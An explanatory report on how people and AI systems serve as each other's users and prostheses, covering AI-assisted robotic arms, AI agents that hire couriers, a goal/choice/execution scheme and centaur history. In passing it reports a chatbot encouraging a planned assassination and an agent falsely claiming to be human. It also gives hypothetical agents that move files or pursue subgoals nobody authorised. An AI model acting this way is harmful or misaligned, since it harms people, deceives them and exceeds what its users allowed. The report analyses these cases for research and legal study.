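# People and AI as each other's users and prostheses: roles, numbers, control and responsibility

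## Agents, users and prostheses

People have always acted through tools and through other people. Some artificial intelligence (AI) systems now carry out what a person wants done, much as an artificial limb does, while others direct people who speak, sign or carry things for the system. Research on these arrangements comes from rehabilitation engineering, robotics, labour studies, law and philosophy, and its central concern is who controls the result and who is responsible for it.

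*AI Co-Pilot Boosts Noninvasive Brain-Computer Interface by Interpreting User Intent* (2025), a report from UCLA's Samueli engineering school, describes a man, paralysed from the waist down, who had to move four blocks across a table with a robotic arm. He wore a cap that recorded the electrical activity of his brain. Software translated the recordings into movements of the arm, while an AI program with a camera inferred what he was trying to do and helped to position the blocks. He finished in about six and a half minutes with the AI program's help and could not finish without it.

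RentAHuman's *Hire humans for any task*, the front page of a website where AI agents can hire people, offers to send someone to "collect a package" and carries the slogan "Give your AI a body". Gadget Review's *Rent-a-Human* reported that one such job, a $40 pickup from a US post office, drew 30 applicants but remained undone. Suppose an AI agent working for a small firm posts a similar listing and a courier takes it. She reads the address, shows her identification at the counter, photographs the parcel and is paid once the agent has approved the photograph. She may never communicate with anyone at the firm. Listings from agents are still less common than listings from humans, even on a site built for agents. YeckehZaare (2026), in *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings*, counted 779 genuine task listings in May 2026, of which 676 came from accounts labelled human and 72 from accounts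 labelled as agents or bots. These labels are self-reported or assigned by the platform.

Most people would say that the man moves the blocks with the arm. That is correct but incomplete, because he could not move them alone and a program did some of the steering. In the courier's case, we could say that she collects the parcel for pay, that the AI agent collects it through her, or that the firm collects it through both of them. Deciding who is acting through whom requires more exact terms than "acting" and "through".

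### The basic terms

"Agent" has two meanings, and both apply to the courier's errand. In computer science, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook, quoted in Andrew's *What is an agent?*, broadly defines an agent as anything that perceives its environment through sensors and acts on it through effectors, the parts that change something. This includes a thermostat. In law and business, an agent is someone who acts for somebody else. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026), a legal study of AI agents that hire people, gives the examples of a lawyer acting for a client and an estate agent acting for a landlord; the client and the landlord are the principals. Definitions of AI agents differ on whether there must be a principal. *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition* (Willison, 2025) defines an AI agent as something that "runs tools in a loop to achieve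 a goal", without specifying whose goal it is. OpenAI's definition, which Willison collected, includes a principal because the system works independently on behalf of the user. It is safer to keep the two meanings separate by defining an agent as something that perceives and acts towards a goal, whether or not it does so for a principal.

A language model on its own only produces text. In the loop in Willison's definition, the surrounding software checks that text for requests to use a tool, such as a web search or an email program, runs the tool, and feeds the result back to the model, which then produces its next request. The loop continues until the model signals that it has finished or someone stops it. The agent can act on the world only through its tools, and most of these handle only digital information. Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes a language-model agent, nicknamed Claudius,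 that ran a small shop in the company's office. Claudius could look for products and set prices, but it had to email a partner company, Andon Labs, to have employees stock the refrigerator.

Such an agent lacks a personal identity as well as hands. Financial Express' *Beyond the bot* includes in its list of jobs picking up parcels that require identification and signing papers where a digital signature will not do. A robot would be of little use for either, since both require an identifiable person.

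An action is a change that an agent brings about in pursuit of a goal. If noise in the brain signal jerks the robotic arm and a block falls to the floor, the man has not acted. Embodiment means having sensors and effectors in the physical world. It comes in degrees, and an agent can borrow it. A model's claims about having a body are not evidence of whether it has one. Anthropic later recalled that Claudius had at one point claimed to be a human wearing a blue blazer, when it had little more than an email account and other people to act on the physical world for it. Hired people can also supply senses. Krook imagines an agent that asks a courier whether food smells bad before it goes on to the customer.

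A user is the party whose goal an action serves and who directs the parts that carry it out. An experiment with monkeys shows why the definition needs both conditions. In *NI-ACT*, Li, Lee and colleagues (2026) took existing recordings from the motor areas of monkeys' brains, made while the animals reached in various directions, and used a short stretch of each recording to tell a simulated robot which of three cubes to pick up. The camera images did not show which cube was the right one. When the researchers substituted a recording of a reach in another direction, the robot's choice changed accordingly. The monkeys' brain activity determined which cube the robot lifted, but the monkeys were not users, because the goals were the experimenters'. No monkey wanted a cube or had ever dealt with the robot. Conversely, a sick man whose daughter orders his medicine is the principal of the errand,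 but she directs it.

Finally, a prosthesis is a part, artificial or human, through which a user perceives, decides or acts. This definition is much wider than the ordinary sense of an artificial leg because an action can go wrong before it reaches a limb. If the camera in the Los Angeles laboratory gets a block's position wrong, or the program mistakes which block the man wants, the arm misses just as it would with a broken motor, and the same questions arise about whose failure it was. Engineers already use the word somewhat more broadly. Li and colleagues mention "cognitive prosthetics", devices that read from the brain the target a person intends to reach and leave the movement to be worked out elsewhere. "Cognitive" there describes the signal the device reads, not help with thinking. A chess program that a player consults during a game is closer to a prosthesis for thinking.

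People acted as prostheses for others before hiring websites existed. People with severe motor disabilities often depend on relatives and carers to fetch and hold things, and *Eye-Tracking-Driven Shared Control for Robotic Arms* (2025) lists less reliance on them as one benefit of an assistive arm. Calling a carer or a courier a prosthesis describes her part in one action and does not change her standing as a person. She can refuse an errand, and she is herself a user when she follows the map on her phone to the post office.

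### Cause, control, responsibility and liability

People who ask who did something may want to know who caused it, who controlled it, who is responsible for it or who is liable for it. A party causes an outcome if it makes a difference to whether the outcome happens. It controls the outcome if it can make the outcome follow its reasons, which includes being able to stop it. The responsible party is the one others may fairly ask to answer for the outcome, and the liable party is the one the law punishes or makes pay for it.

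One errand can spread these over four parties. Suppose the firm manages flats and has an AI agent arrange the collection of tenants' parcels. The manager who set up the agent gave it a tenant list she knew was out of date, told nobody, and went on holiday. A supervisor on shift sees each job on his screen and can cancel it. The agent uses the list to write an instruction for the courier, who in good faith takes a parcel that belongs to a neighbour.

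The courier is the nearest cause of the loss, but the agent that wrote the instruction and the manager's bad list are also causes. The supervisor had control, since one click would have stopped the courier, but the name on his screen matched the list and he had no reason to click. The manager should answer for the loss. If the supervisor had known that the list was wrong, he would share the responsibility. In a legal system that makes employers pay for their employees' mistakes at work, the firm owes the neighbour compensation.

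Having control is also different from feeling in control. *Semi-Autonomous Robotic Arm Reaching With Hybrid Gaze–Brain Machine Interface* (Zeng, Shen and colleagues, 2020) cites earlier user studies in which people had a weaker sense of agency, the sense of being the one who acts, when command of an assistive arm switched back and forth between them and the robot. That finding is about people's experience and does not by itself show how much of the movement they controlled.

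In at least one court case, an AI system contributed to a crime and no one was held liable for its contribution. In 2021 Jaswant Singh Chail told a chatbot on the companion app Replika that he meant to kill Queen Elizabeth II, and the chatbot encouraged him. Police arrested him in the grounds of a royal residence, where he was carrying a crossbow. According to Krook, the sentencing judge found that the encouragement was part of the reason for the crime, but reached no conclusion about the chatbot's culpability and did not dwell on the company's. Krook thinks a human who had written the same words would probably have been guilty as an accessory. The chatbot could not be convicted because it has no legal personhood.

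Krook fears that AI agents will make such gaps common, because neither the user nor the developer has complete control over what an agent does. But a person who cannot foresee each step an agent will take can often still withhold the credit card or shut the agent down, which is a coarse form of control in the sense given above. A person can be liable with even less control than that. Krook proposes strict liability, which requires no proof of a guilty mind, for users and hired people when the risk is common knowledge.

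### The centaur

A centaur is a person and a machine that act as one unit, usually with the person directing. The name comes from the creature of Greek myth with a human head and torso on a horse's body. The comparison is older than computer chess, where most accounts of it begin. The earliest example in O'Toole's *centaur / reverse centaur* (2026), a post to the American Dialect Society's mailing list, is from 1929, when the novelist Booth Tarkington described racing drivers and stunt pilots as centaurs made real. In 1944 the Norwegian economist Wilhelm Keilhau applied the comparison to soldiers in tank turrets.

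In those passages the machine supplies speed or armour and the human head stays on top. W. Grey Walter, a British neurologist, went further at a congress of cybernetics in London in 1969. He started with replacement hands and legs, which might need a direct connection to the nervous system. He then mentioned a system he and his colleagues had already tried for controlling a computer with the electric waves that precede a voluntary decision, and went on to imagine a "cybernetic Centaur or even Minotaur". A Minotaur has a bull's head on a human body, so the image suits what later writers call a reverse centaur, a person who serves as the body of a machine that sets the task and the pace.

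How the word "centaur" entered chess is less clear than popular accounts suggest. After losing to IBM's computer Deep Blue in 1997, the world champion Garry Kasparov proposed that humans and computers play as partners (Internet Chess Club, 2025). He played the first such match against Veselin Topalov in León, Spain, in June 1998. Each player had a program for exploring the results of candidate moves, according to History of Information's *The First "Advanced" or "Freestyle" or "Centaur" Human & Computer Chess Event*. Kasparov himself called the format "advanced chess", as WGBH's *Garry Kasparov and the Game of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) also reports. "Centaur" appears in an online discussion of December 2001, where one chess enthusiast explains it to another as if it were already in use, and by 2003 the chess publisher ChessBase had a "Centaur Room" on its website. A 2015 magazine article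 credits Kasparov with coining the term, but O'Toole and his fellow list members looked for evidence of that and had found none by August 2026.

Chess also changed the comparison, because a chess program contributes calculation rather than muscle. The human still picks the move and makes it, but the machine is nearer to the head than to the hooves. In 2005, two amateurs with ordinary desktop computers won a tournament open to any combination of people and machines, finishing ahead of chess masters with better hardware. *Effective Generative AI* (Saghafian and Idan, 2024) quotes Kasparov's conclusion that a weak player with a machine and a better process had outdone both a strong computer alone and a strong player with a machine and an inferior process. He was judging the chess engines of that time, so his conclusion does not show that a human partner would add anything to a present one. His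 point about process has held up better, because it attributes some of a pair's strength to how the two divide the work.

Since then the word has spread and its meaning has loosened. Robert Work, a US deputy defence secretary, championed "centaur" weapons systems that would require human control. Saghafian and Idan would reserve the name for a merger, in which human intuition feeds into what the algorithm learns, as opposed to a partnership of two separate parties. By that test Kasparov and his program at León were only partners, although Saghafian and Idan cite chess as the idea's great success. *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* (Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas, 2026) uses the word more broadly, for composite actors of any size: one human who directs many AI agents, one AI that serves many humans, or shifting groups of both. The essay sets out a programme more than it presents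 evidence, but it drops the decades-old assumption, taken from the mythical animal, that a centaur combines one human and one machine.

### Roles and numbers

We can therefore ask of any such combination who plays which role and how many are on each side. The roles are the one whose goal the action serves, the one who chooses the action, and the one who carries it out. A configuration is a particular division of these roles among people and AI systems, so the man with the robotic arm and the firm with its courier have different configurations. As for numbers, when there is one agent and one courier, someone at the firm can intervene by phone. When several instances (running copies of the same model) have arranged fifty errands that are all in progress, the supervisor can still cancel any of them, but he first has to notice which one needs cancelling.

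The number of participants means little until their roles are settled. For example, fifty couriers who each decide how to do the job are a different arrangement from fifty who follow an agent's typed instructions step by step.

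## Who sets the goal, who chooses the act, who carries it out

An action involves three roles: setting the goal, choosing the act and carrying it out. The goal defines what would count as success, and the act is chosen from the possible ways to reach it. Either a person or an AI can fill each role, which gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 configurations.

This scheme was devised for this report and is not an established classification. The closest published scheme, in *Do We Have the Knowledge We Need?* (Marx, Maia Avelino and colleagues, 2026), covers decisions in companies. It splits an action into a trigger, a decision and an execution, with optional checks after the decision and after the execution. People and AI systems can divide these stages between them. A trigger is not a goal. In one of the paper's factory examples, a painted car part arrives on the line, an AI system judges whether the paint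 is sound, and the part moves on or is removed. The part's arrival starts the action, but the manufacturer's goal is to sell cars without scratches. The table below starts from the goal because working out who should answer for a result requires knowing whose goal it served.

| Goal | Choice | Execution | Example | Relation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | Person | Person | A woman tells her brother which counter to go to and when, and he collects her parcel | No AI; the brother is her prosthesis |
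| Person | Person | AI | An editor has an AI agent replace one name with another throughout a manuscript | The AI is a prosthesis for acting |
| Person | AI | Person | A driver takes the turns that a navigation program picks | The AI is a prosthesis for deciding |
| Person | AI | AI | A manufacturer has an AI system inspect painted parts and remove the faulty ones | Ordinary delegation to an AI |
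| AI | Person | Person | An AI agent, unprompted, offers a reward for finding the cause of a power cut, and an electrician works out how to look and then looks | Delegation to a person |
| AI | Person | AI | A laboratory AI settles on a property to seek in new materials, a chemist picks the sample to make, and a robot makes it | The person is a prosthesis for deciding |
| AI | AI | Person | An AI agent decides, unprompted, to compare market prices and tells a hired person which stalls to photograph | The person is a prosthesis for acting |
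| AI | AI | AI | An AI agent goes looking for cheaper storage that nobody asked for and moves its files there | No person takes part |

The last four examples are invented, and they assume that an AI can set a goal, which is open to dispute. If it cannot, the goal belongs to whoever deployed the system, and the first place in each of those configurations changes from AI to person. Claudius, the agent that ran Anthropic's office shop, is easy to misclassify. Anthropic gave it the shop to run, Claudius chose the stock, and people put the stock in the refrigerator, so the configuration (goal, choice, execution) was person–AI–person. It looks like AI–AI–person if one overlooks Anthropic's part.

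The last column of the table calls a party a prosthesis of whoever set the goal if it only chooses the act or only carries it out, and a delegate if it does both. A delegate still fits the wide definition of a prosthesis, because the user decides and acts through it. The separate word is useful because a delegate can choose badly or carry out a good choice badly, and the user may not have watched either step.

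Applying the rule also requires knowing which party fills each place, because the table records only what kind of party it is. Person–AI–person covers both the driver, who wants to arrive and turns the wheel, and a worker who follows a program's instructions for an employer's benefit. The driver is the user and only the program is a prosthesis, but in the second case the worker is a prosthesis too. *From Tool to Agent* (2026), a study of workplace AI in healthcare, finance and management, found arrangements like the worker's in its management cases, where workers organised their actions around the system's output as the default directive. Participants in healthcare kept the choice, and one said that "we make the final call" and that the AI was still in the background.

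### The parcel case

Ana asks her AI assistant to fetch a parcel from the post office. The assistant finds the collection notice in her email, hires Ben through a website and sends him the address and the tracking number. Ben takes the wrong parcel. He photographs it on the counter, the assistant accepts the photograph, and Ben receives his fee.

Ana and Ben are fictional, but people can already buy and sell most of this errand. ClawKit's *rentahuman* lists an add-on that lets an AI agent hire people. It recommends the add-on for when "the user needs something done in the physical world", and its first example is picking up packages. According to Built In's *At RentAHuman, AI Is the Boss and Humans Are ‘Meatworkers’*, the platform holds the agent's money during the job. The worker typically uploads a photograph with a timestamp or location tag, and the platform automatically releases the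 payment when the agent approves the work. JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026) describes the typical hiring agent as working for someone in Ana's position, a company or developer who connected it to the platform.

Ana set the goal, the assistant chose the act and Ben carried it out, so the configuration is person–AI–person. In this reference's terms, Ana is the only user, because only she wants the parcel. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) defines an AI agent's user as the entity, human or AI, that issues the initial request for its services, and allows that an agent can be a user while being used itself. If we extended that definition to hired people, the assistant would be Ben's user.

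The mistake doesn't affect the configuration, which would have been the same if Ben had brought the right parcel. But the three places show where the error arose. The tracking number was correct, so the error arose in the execution, and the assistant's check then missed it. If the assistant had copied the number from the wrong email and Ben had matched it exactly, the error would have arisen in the choice, and the configuration would still be person–AI–person.

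Other changes do put the case in a different category. If Ana hires Ben herself and sends him the number, the case becomes person–person–person. Dallas Innovates' *‘RentAHuman’ Platform Includes North Texans Who Can Be Rented by AI Agents* confirms that customers can either contact a worker directly or leave the hiring to their own agent. If the assistant sends and directs a delivery robot, the case becomes person–AI–AI. If Ana steers that robot through its camera, picks the parcel on her screen, and leaves only the walking and gripping to its software, the case becomes person–person–AI.

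Smaller changes to the instructions matter as much as replacing Ben. If the assistant tells him only that Ana must have her parcel by six, and he has to find out where it is and how to get it, he chooses the act. The errand is then person–person–person, even though an AI hired him. If Ana never asked for the parcel, and the assistant ordered the pickup after seeing the collection notice, the errand is AI–AI–person. But if she had told the assistant months earlier to deal with her post, the goal is hers and the errand is still person–AI–person. Ben can change the configuration too. If he sees that the other parcel contains a phone and takes it on purpose, he sets the goal of the theft, chooses the act and carries it out.

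The configuration is the same whether Ben earns five dollars or fifty, and whether or not he knows that an AI hired him, though these differences might matter a great deal to him or Ana.

### Cases that strain the scheme

Work often changes hands partway through. *Atria Dawn* (2026) includes a survey that asked participants about the most consequential difficulty in each of 588 research tasks done with AI agents, and how work resumed afterwards. In 447 tasks, about three quarters, a person helped, for instance by supplying context, changing the method, editing part of the output or taking over. A task that ends in a takeover may begin as person–AI–AI and finish as person–person–person, so no single configuration describes it.

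The obvious remedy is to classify each act separately. Ana's errand then divides into the hiring, which is person–AI–AI, and the pickup, which is person–AI–person. How finely to divide is a matter of judgement. *Exploring Collaboration Patterns and Strategies in Human-AI Co-creation* (Zhang, Wang and Yi, 2025), a review of 134 papers on creative work with AI, treats granularity as one aspect of how agency is distributed, alongside where it lies and how it shifts. To find out what went wrong, the sensible unit is the act that failed, here the pickup. Dividing by time does not help when control is shared. When a man's brain signals and a program's corrections jointly steer a robotic arm, there may be no moment when the man or the program alone is choosing the movement.

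A second difficulty is that people rarely state a goal completely. "Fetch my parcel" leaves open how much to spend and whether Ben may sign in Ana's name. Filling in such details normally counts as choosing the act, but if the request is vague enough, whoever fills them in also decides what success means, and so supplies much of the goal. Marx and colleagues contrast finding the cheapest vendor, a goal that a company can measure, with improving workers' health, which is ambiguous. An AI told to improve workers' health could aim for fewer days of sick leave or for less back pain. The first aim might lead it to discourage absence, and the second to buy new chairs.

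*Acting with AI* (2026), a proposal about liability for harm, calls it "autonomous drift" when an agent changes its own intermediate subgoals, or starts using tools in ways nobody vetted, without confirming this with the user. At the other end, a person uses AI as a pure tool, controlling each step and deciding what to do with each output. Under the proposal, the legal treatment would depend on whether the harmful steps were still part of an undertaking that someone had authorised. This is a reasonable test for the table as well, although it can be hard to decide what someone authorised. Ana authorised a pickup, but probably not a forged signature, even if the clerk would not release the parcel without one.

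Changing the circumstances can help to tell a subgoal from a new goal. Suppose a neighbour brings Ana her parcel before Ben sets out, and the assistant finds out. If the assistant cancels the job, hiring Ben was only a means to what Ana wanted. If it sends him anyway, it may be pursuing something else, or it may just have no way to cancel. Telling these two explanations apart would require observing the assistant across many such changes.

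A person can also officially set a complete goal while contributing little to it. *Atria Dawn* concludes that people decide the goal while agents generate most of the options and nearly all of the output. Among tasks that participants rated infeasible without AI, however, it counts a goal as selected by a person even when the person picked it from an AI's proposals. A researcher who brought their own question would therefore be counted the same way as one who chose a question from an AI's list. *The Dynamic Organization of Sustained Human-AI Cognition* (2026) distinguishes who executes from who governs, and points out that someone may perform many of the operations while accepting the problem, the criteria and the direction from an AI. The table shows the division of work more reliably than it shows this kind of influence.

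Approval is the hardest case, and a common one. Suppose the assistant shows Ana a message that reads "Hire Ben for $25?" and she taps "yes". *Human-Artificial Interaction in the Age of Agentic AI* (Borghoff, Bottoni and Pareschi, 2025) represents such a step with a Petri net, a diagram of a process in which a step can happen only when all of its required inputs are present. In the paper's example, the system assigns a task only when it has both a plan from a language model and an approval from a human. The assignment needs both parties, so each is a cause of it. Whether Ana also makes the choice depends on what she could refuse. She saw Ben's name and price, and could have turned him down if she had known he was careless, so she helped choose the courier. She did not see the tracking number, so she had no part in choosing the parcel. If she gets forty such messages an hour and taps "yes"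 without reading them, the assistant is choosing the couriers too, even though she could still refuse them.

Marx and colleagues handle approval by making checks a separate stage. In their paint-inspection example, if a new kind of part arrives, the AI system goes on judging and sorting while a person checks the results. Adding a fourth column for checks would double the table to sixteen rows, and it is usually enough to note separately who could have stopped the act. Checks by machines can also be light. The assistant approved Ben's photograph because it showed a parcel on a post-office counter, and gave it about as much scrutiny as Ana gave the message about the fee.

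When a person and an AI each make part of a choice, a graded scale describes it better than a table that assigns each role to one or the other. *Human-AI Collaboration at Scale* (2026), a study of 250,000 conversations, uses a five-level scale of human agency that Shao and colleagues published in 2025. The scale runs from tasks the AI handles alone, through equal partnership, to tasks in which the AI cannot function without continuous human involvement. The study assigns the level based on the conversation, which suits work done within it. Ana's conversation with her assistant would probably be rated as needing minimal human input, even though a human did all the walking.

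The table also leaves out cases where several actors share a place. *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (2026) allows one actor to perform several activities and several actors to contribute to the same one, and it treats a team as a single actor when the differences among its members do not matter to the analysis. "Person" in the table must likewise cover groups, since the manufacturer with the inspection line is a company. The number of parties on each side, which Bratton counts in *Agentworld*, is a separate question.

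### What other classifications add

The eight configurations describe who does what. Other classifications describe how the parties interact, how closely they are joined, or how the arrangement affects the person's view of herself.

Holter and El-Assady (2024), in *Deconstructing Human-AI Collaboration*, classify systems by agency, interaction and adaptation. They drew 17 dimensions from the literature and reduced them to nine through interviews with nine researchers. Agency covers who decides how to proceed, which may be humans, AI or both. They also distinguish roles that follow rules fixed in advance from roles that emerge during the work. The roles are fixed when, for example, a person drives a car in the city and an AI drives it on the highway. In one of their case studies, six AI agents help an analyst refine a model that sorts documents by topic. At first the analyst leads and the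 agents only collect data, but once they have learned her preferences they begin to make changes automatically. Holter and El-Assady class this as negotiated. The table would show that both systems change configuration, but not why.

The table also leaves out interaction and adaptation. Holter and El-Assady distinguish guidance that points out options, ranks them or recommends a single one. Ana's assistant could list three couriers, rank them or name only Ben. If she picks the courier each time, the hiring is person–person–AI in all three versions, but her choice means much less when the assistant names only Ben. The assistant may also adapt. If it learns that she always accepts the cheapest courier, it may stop asking her, and the choice becomes the assistant's without her deciding to hand it over.

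Their scheme models all agents as equal participants and has no separate dimension for execution, which the parcel case needs. "Mixed" agency could therefore describe Ana and her assistant planning together and leave out Ben. They also considered a dimension for when each party has agency, but dropped it because it varied too much with the task. That is a fair reason for a general classification, but it leaves role swaps as awkward to describe there as in the table. Zhang and colleagues come closer to separating execution, because they distinguish agency, the intentional start of an action, from control, the concrete means of executing it. Their use of "control" differs from the one defined earlier.

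Borghoff and colleagues distinguish systems by how closely humans and AI are joined. In a multi-agent system, they remain separate and cooperate by exchanging messages under set rules. In a "Centaurian" system, they merge into one decision-making unit. In either kind, a person can set the goal while an AI carries out part of the act. The difference matters in practice because a company that emails instructions to an AI agent can read what it sent and what came back, whereas a man whose brain signals are blended with a program's corrections cannot easily tell his own share of a movement from the program's.

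The line between the two types is less firm than the biological comparison suggests. Borghoff and colleagues describe a swarm of robots directed by a satellite, with a language model that suggests changes to the robots' paths and human operators who review the suggestions. They regard the swarm as mainly a multi-agent system but call the review Centaurian. Ana also reviews a suggestion when the assistant proposes Ben, yet few people would say that she and the assistant have merged. Borghoff and colleagues present a formal model with illustrations but do not measure how such teams perform, so their work cannot show at what point close cooperation turns into a single unit.

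*AI-Mediated Self* (2026), a review of 102 papers on human–computer interaction, classifies how close a person and an AI are by how far the AI's contributions enter the person's self-understanding. They are separated when she treats the AI as a bounded tool, such as a grammar checker, and coordinated when she works with it but keeps track of who contributed what. They are integrated when its output shapes how she presents or remembers herself, as when a teenager adopts a college essay that an AI wrote. They are merged when the boundary between her thoughts and the AI's suggestions disappears. The review acknowledges that the literature has little on merged relations, and it presents the scale as an interpretation of the papers, which did not measure it.

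The scale shows that the same configuration can mean quite different things to the person in it. Ana could ask her assistant to buy stamps or to write to her sister, and both would be person–AI–AI. She would hardly care whose idea the stamps were, but she might later remember the letter as her own, or feel that it never was. The review separates this meaning from the job a system does. In one study it covers, participants experienced AI-written letters from their future selves as representations of themselves, but often thought of chat-based agents as friends or counsellors. Felt closeness is still a poor guide to who chose the words. Someone may feel that a letter is entirely hers after changing one adjective, or disown a letter when she wrote every sentence because an AI suggested the subject.

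## AI as part of a person's action

A person's feeling that a letter is hers also does not show whether the AI that helped her write it is part of her. A prosthesis in the wide sense need not be part of its user. Ben, for example, does not become part of Ana when he carries her parcel. It is less obvious whether a notebook, an artificial hand or a chatbot is part of its user, and philosophers of mind have argued about such cases for almost thirty years.

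### When a tool counts as part of the agent

*The Extended Mind* (Clark and Chalmers, 1998) begins with the computer game Tetris, in which players fit falling shapes into gaps. A player can turn a shape in her head, which takes about 1,000 milliseconds, or press a button, which takes about 300, including the time to select it. Players often press the button to find out whether a shape fits. Clark and Chalmers then imagine a player whose brain implant turns the shape as fast as the button does. If the implant's work is part of her thinking, they see no good reason to exclude the button's work merely because it happens outside her skull. Their general rule, known as the parity principle, is that a process in the outside world is part of someone's thinking if we would readily call it thinking had it happened in the head.

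Clark and Chalmers then extend the argument to beliefs. Inga wants to visit a museum, remembers that it is on 53rd Street and walks there. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, finds the address in a notebook he carries everywhere, and walks there too. Clark and Chalmers hold that Otto believed the museum was on 53rd Street before he opened the notebook, just as Inga believed it before she searched her memory. If he had written "51st Street" by mistake, he would have walked to 51st Street with nothing different inside his head.

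Without limits, this reasoning would make every library part of its readers' minds. Clark and Chalmers therefore set four conditions, which *The Locus of Agency in Extended Cognitive Systems* (Tomczyk 2023) lists as constancy of use, ease of access, trust and prior endorsement. Otto always has the notebook with him, can easily look things up in it and accepts what he reads without checking. Each entry is there because he consciously accepted it at some earlier time. Later, Kim Sterelny added that the tool should fit the person's habits and that those habits should have changed to fit the tool. Robert Clowes added that the person should be able to inspect and correct the tool.

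Critics reply, as 1000-Word Philosophy's *The Extended Mind* (2014) explains, that Otto may be tightly coupled to his notebook without its being part of his mind. A kite responds to every tug on its string and is still not part of the child who flies it. Clark and Chalmers answer that explaining Otto's walk by his belief that the notebook contains the address adds a needless step, just as it would to explain Inga's walk by her beliefs about her own memory. This answer will persuade people who think that anything that plays the role of a belief is a belief. Others can accept that the notebook meets all four conditions and still say that Otto's mind does not extend beyond his body. For them, the conditions remain a useful measure of how heavily he depends on the notebook.

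### A notebook, a hand and a chatbot

Otto's notebook passes because Clark and Chalmers designed the case that way. An ordinary shopping list fails because its owner throws it away after one trip. Even Otto's notebook is easier to tamper with than Inga's memory. Someone could change an entry while he sleeps, and he would trust it and be misled.

The four conditions fit a prosthetic hand only loosely, because Clark and Chalmers wrote them for stored beliefs. The wearer has the hand with her all day and has trained with it, but she may have to watch the fingers to know what they are doing. *Re-Inventing Ourselves* (Clark, 2007) offers a better test for limbs by distinguishing using a tool from incorporating it. Someone who merely uses a stick works out from its length what she can reach. Once she has incorporated it, she no longer needs the calculation, because her nervous system has adjusted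 to treat whatever the stick can reach as near.

Experiments with monkeys have found such adjustments. Some neurons in macaques respond both to a touch on the hand and to the sight of something near it. After the animals had spent five minutes pulling in food with a rake, some of these neurons responded to things anywhere along the rake. Merely holding the rake did not have this effect. In another experiment, Carmena and colleagues implanted 320 electrodes in a monkey's brain and let the animal control a cursor with its brain activity alone. They then made the signals drive a robot arm, which moved the cursor. The arm added a delay of 60 to 90 milliseconds, and the monkey's performance dropped sharply. The monkey needed two days of practice to recover, and the responses of its neurons changed over the long term.

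By this test an artificial hand can become part of the body, and practice matters more than what the hand is made of. The test is harder to pass for a hand whose software keeps learning, because a brain can adapt to a fixed delay but presumably takes longer to adapt to a hand that responds differently every week.

A chatbot is easy to access, since most people carry one on their phones, but its constancy is less certain. Clark told New Scientist that people who extend their minds with generative AI become vulnerable if the service is ever unavailable. Trust is also a problem, because chatbots sometimes invent facts. Sensible users therefore check important answers, and the more carefully they check, the less the chatbot resembles Otto's notebook. Tomczyk points out that uncritical reliance, which makes a tool most like a part of the mind, also leaves its user open to manipulation. She suggests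 consciously accepting the tool at the start and checking its reliability from time to time.

A person can use the same chatbot in two ways, depending on whether they have already endorsed the information it gives them. If Otto tells his chatbot the museum's address and asks for it a week later, the chatbot serves as his notebook, because he has already accepted that information. If he asks which museum he would enjoy and gets a new suggestion, he has never considered or accepted the answer before, so it is hard to say that he believed it all along. The chatbot may have done some of his thinking, but it has not stored a belief of his.

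In *Extending Minds with Generative AI* (2025), Clark argues that humans are by nature builders of hybrid thinking systems, which readily absorb non-biological resources, and that we should judge AI's threats and promises with this in mind. In an interview that Downes quotes, he says that outside information counts as part of a person's extended mind if it is properly integrated with what the brain knows, and he expects more personalised AI to make this familiar. The long human history of absorbing tools is a good reason to think that some chatbots could qualify as part of a person's mind, but whether a particular one does depends on the person's habits and on what she asks it for.

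Noller (2025), in *4E cognition and the coevolution of human–AI interaction*, goes further and treats language models as constituents of human agency. In his view, they take part in our thinking through dialogue, whereas a stick or a hand takes part through the body. He also reports criticism that such accounts are too optimistic. Haraldsen, for instance, argues that many digital systems serve companies whose interests differ from those of their users. A company might pay to appear in a chatbot's recommendations, whereas nobody profits from which museum Otto's notebook sends him to. Otto could meet all four conditions with such a chatbot and be worse off for it. *Generative midtended cognition* (2024) considers AI that contributes while a person is drawing or writing, and describes a further risk that people will lose creative skills and feel alienated from their own work.

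### How shared control works

In shared control, software contributes to a movement while the person is making it. A common design estimates the person's goal, works out a command that would serve it and combines that command with the person's own, many times a second.

Suppose a woman is steering a robotic arm towards a table with a red cup and a blue cup on it. Before she moves, the software treats the two cups as equally likely targets. The arm then drifts left, and the software calculates that people heading for the red cup make this movement three times as often as people heading for the blue one. Bayes' rule multiplies the earlier odds by this ratio, so the odds are now three to one for the red cup, a probability of 75%. But if she has taken the blue cup nine times out of ten and the software starts from that record, the same movement still leaves the odds at three to one for blue.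 If she is reaching for the red cup this time, the software will help her towards the blue one.

Next the software computes a command that would bring the arm to the likelier cup and keep it clear of obstacles. It blends the two commands with the formula

u = (1 − α)·u_person + α·u_machine

where u is the command that goes to the motors, u_person is the woman's command and u_machine is the software's. The number α, between 0 and 1, is the machine's share. At 0 she steers alone, and at 1 the software does. Some designs fix α in advance, and others raise it as the software becomes more confident about the goal.

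Say that she steers 30° to the left, the software proposes 10° to the right and α is 0.6. Counting left as positive, the blended command is 0.4 × 30 + 0.6 × (−10) = 12 − 6 = 6, so the arm goes 6° to the left, a direction that neither she nor the software proposed. Sometimes a compromise is worse than either proposal. If a vase stands almost straight ahead, the arm would pass safely to its left under her command and safely to its right under the software's, but under the blended command it may knock the vase over, and it would be hard to say whose mistake that was.

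How much control she has depends on more than the value of α. As long as the software's proposal stays the same, each extra degree she steers moves the arm by 0.4°. She could still get her 30° by steering 90° to the left, since 0.4 × 90 − 6 = 30, but she would have to know roughly what the software was adding and be physically able to steer that hard. If the software treats her effort as evidence that it has predicted the wrong cup, its proposal will move towards hers and she will need to steer less. A switch that sets α to zero would give her more control than either of these, if she can steer well enough alone.

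### The brain-computer interface trial

The best-known recent test of such a system is the UCLA study, published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025, in which a paralysed man moved blocks with a robotic arm. Four people took part, three of them without any motor impairment. They also used their brain signals to steer a cursor to eight targets on a screen, holding it on each for at least half a second. All four were faster with the AI copilot, and the paralysed man hit targets at 3.9 times his rate without it.

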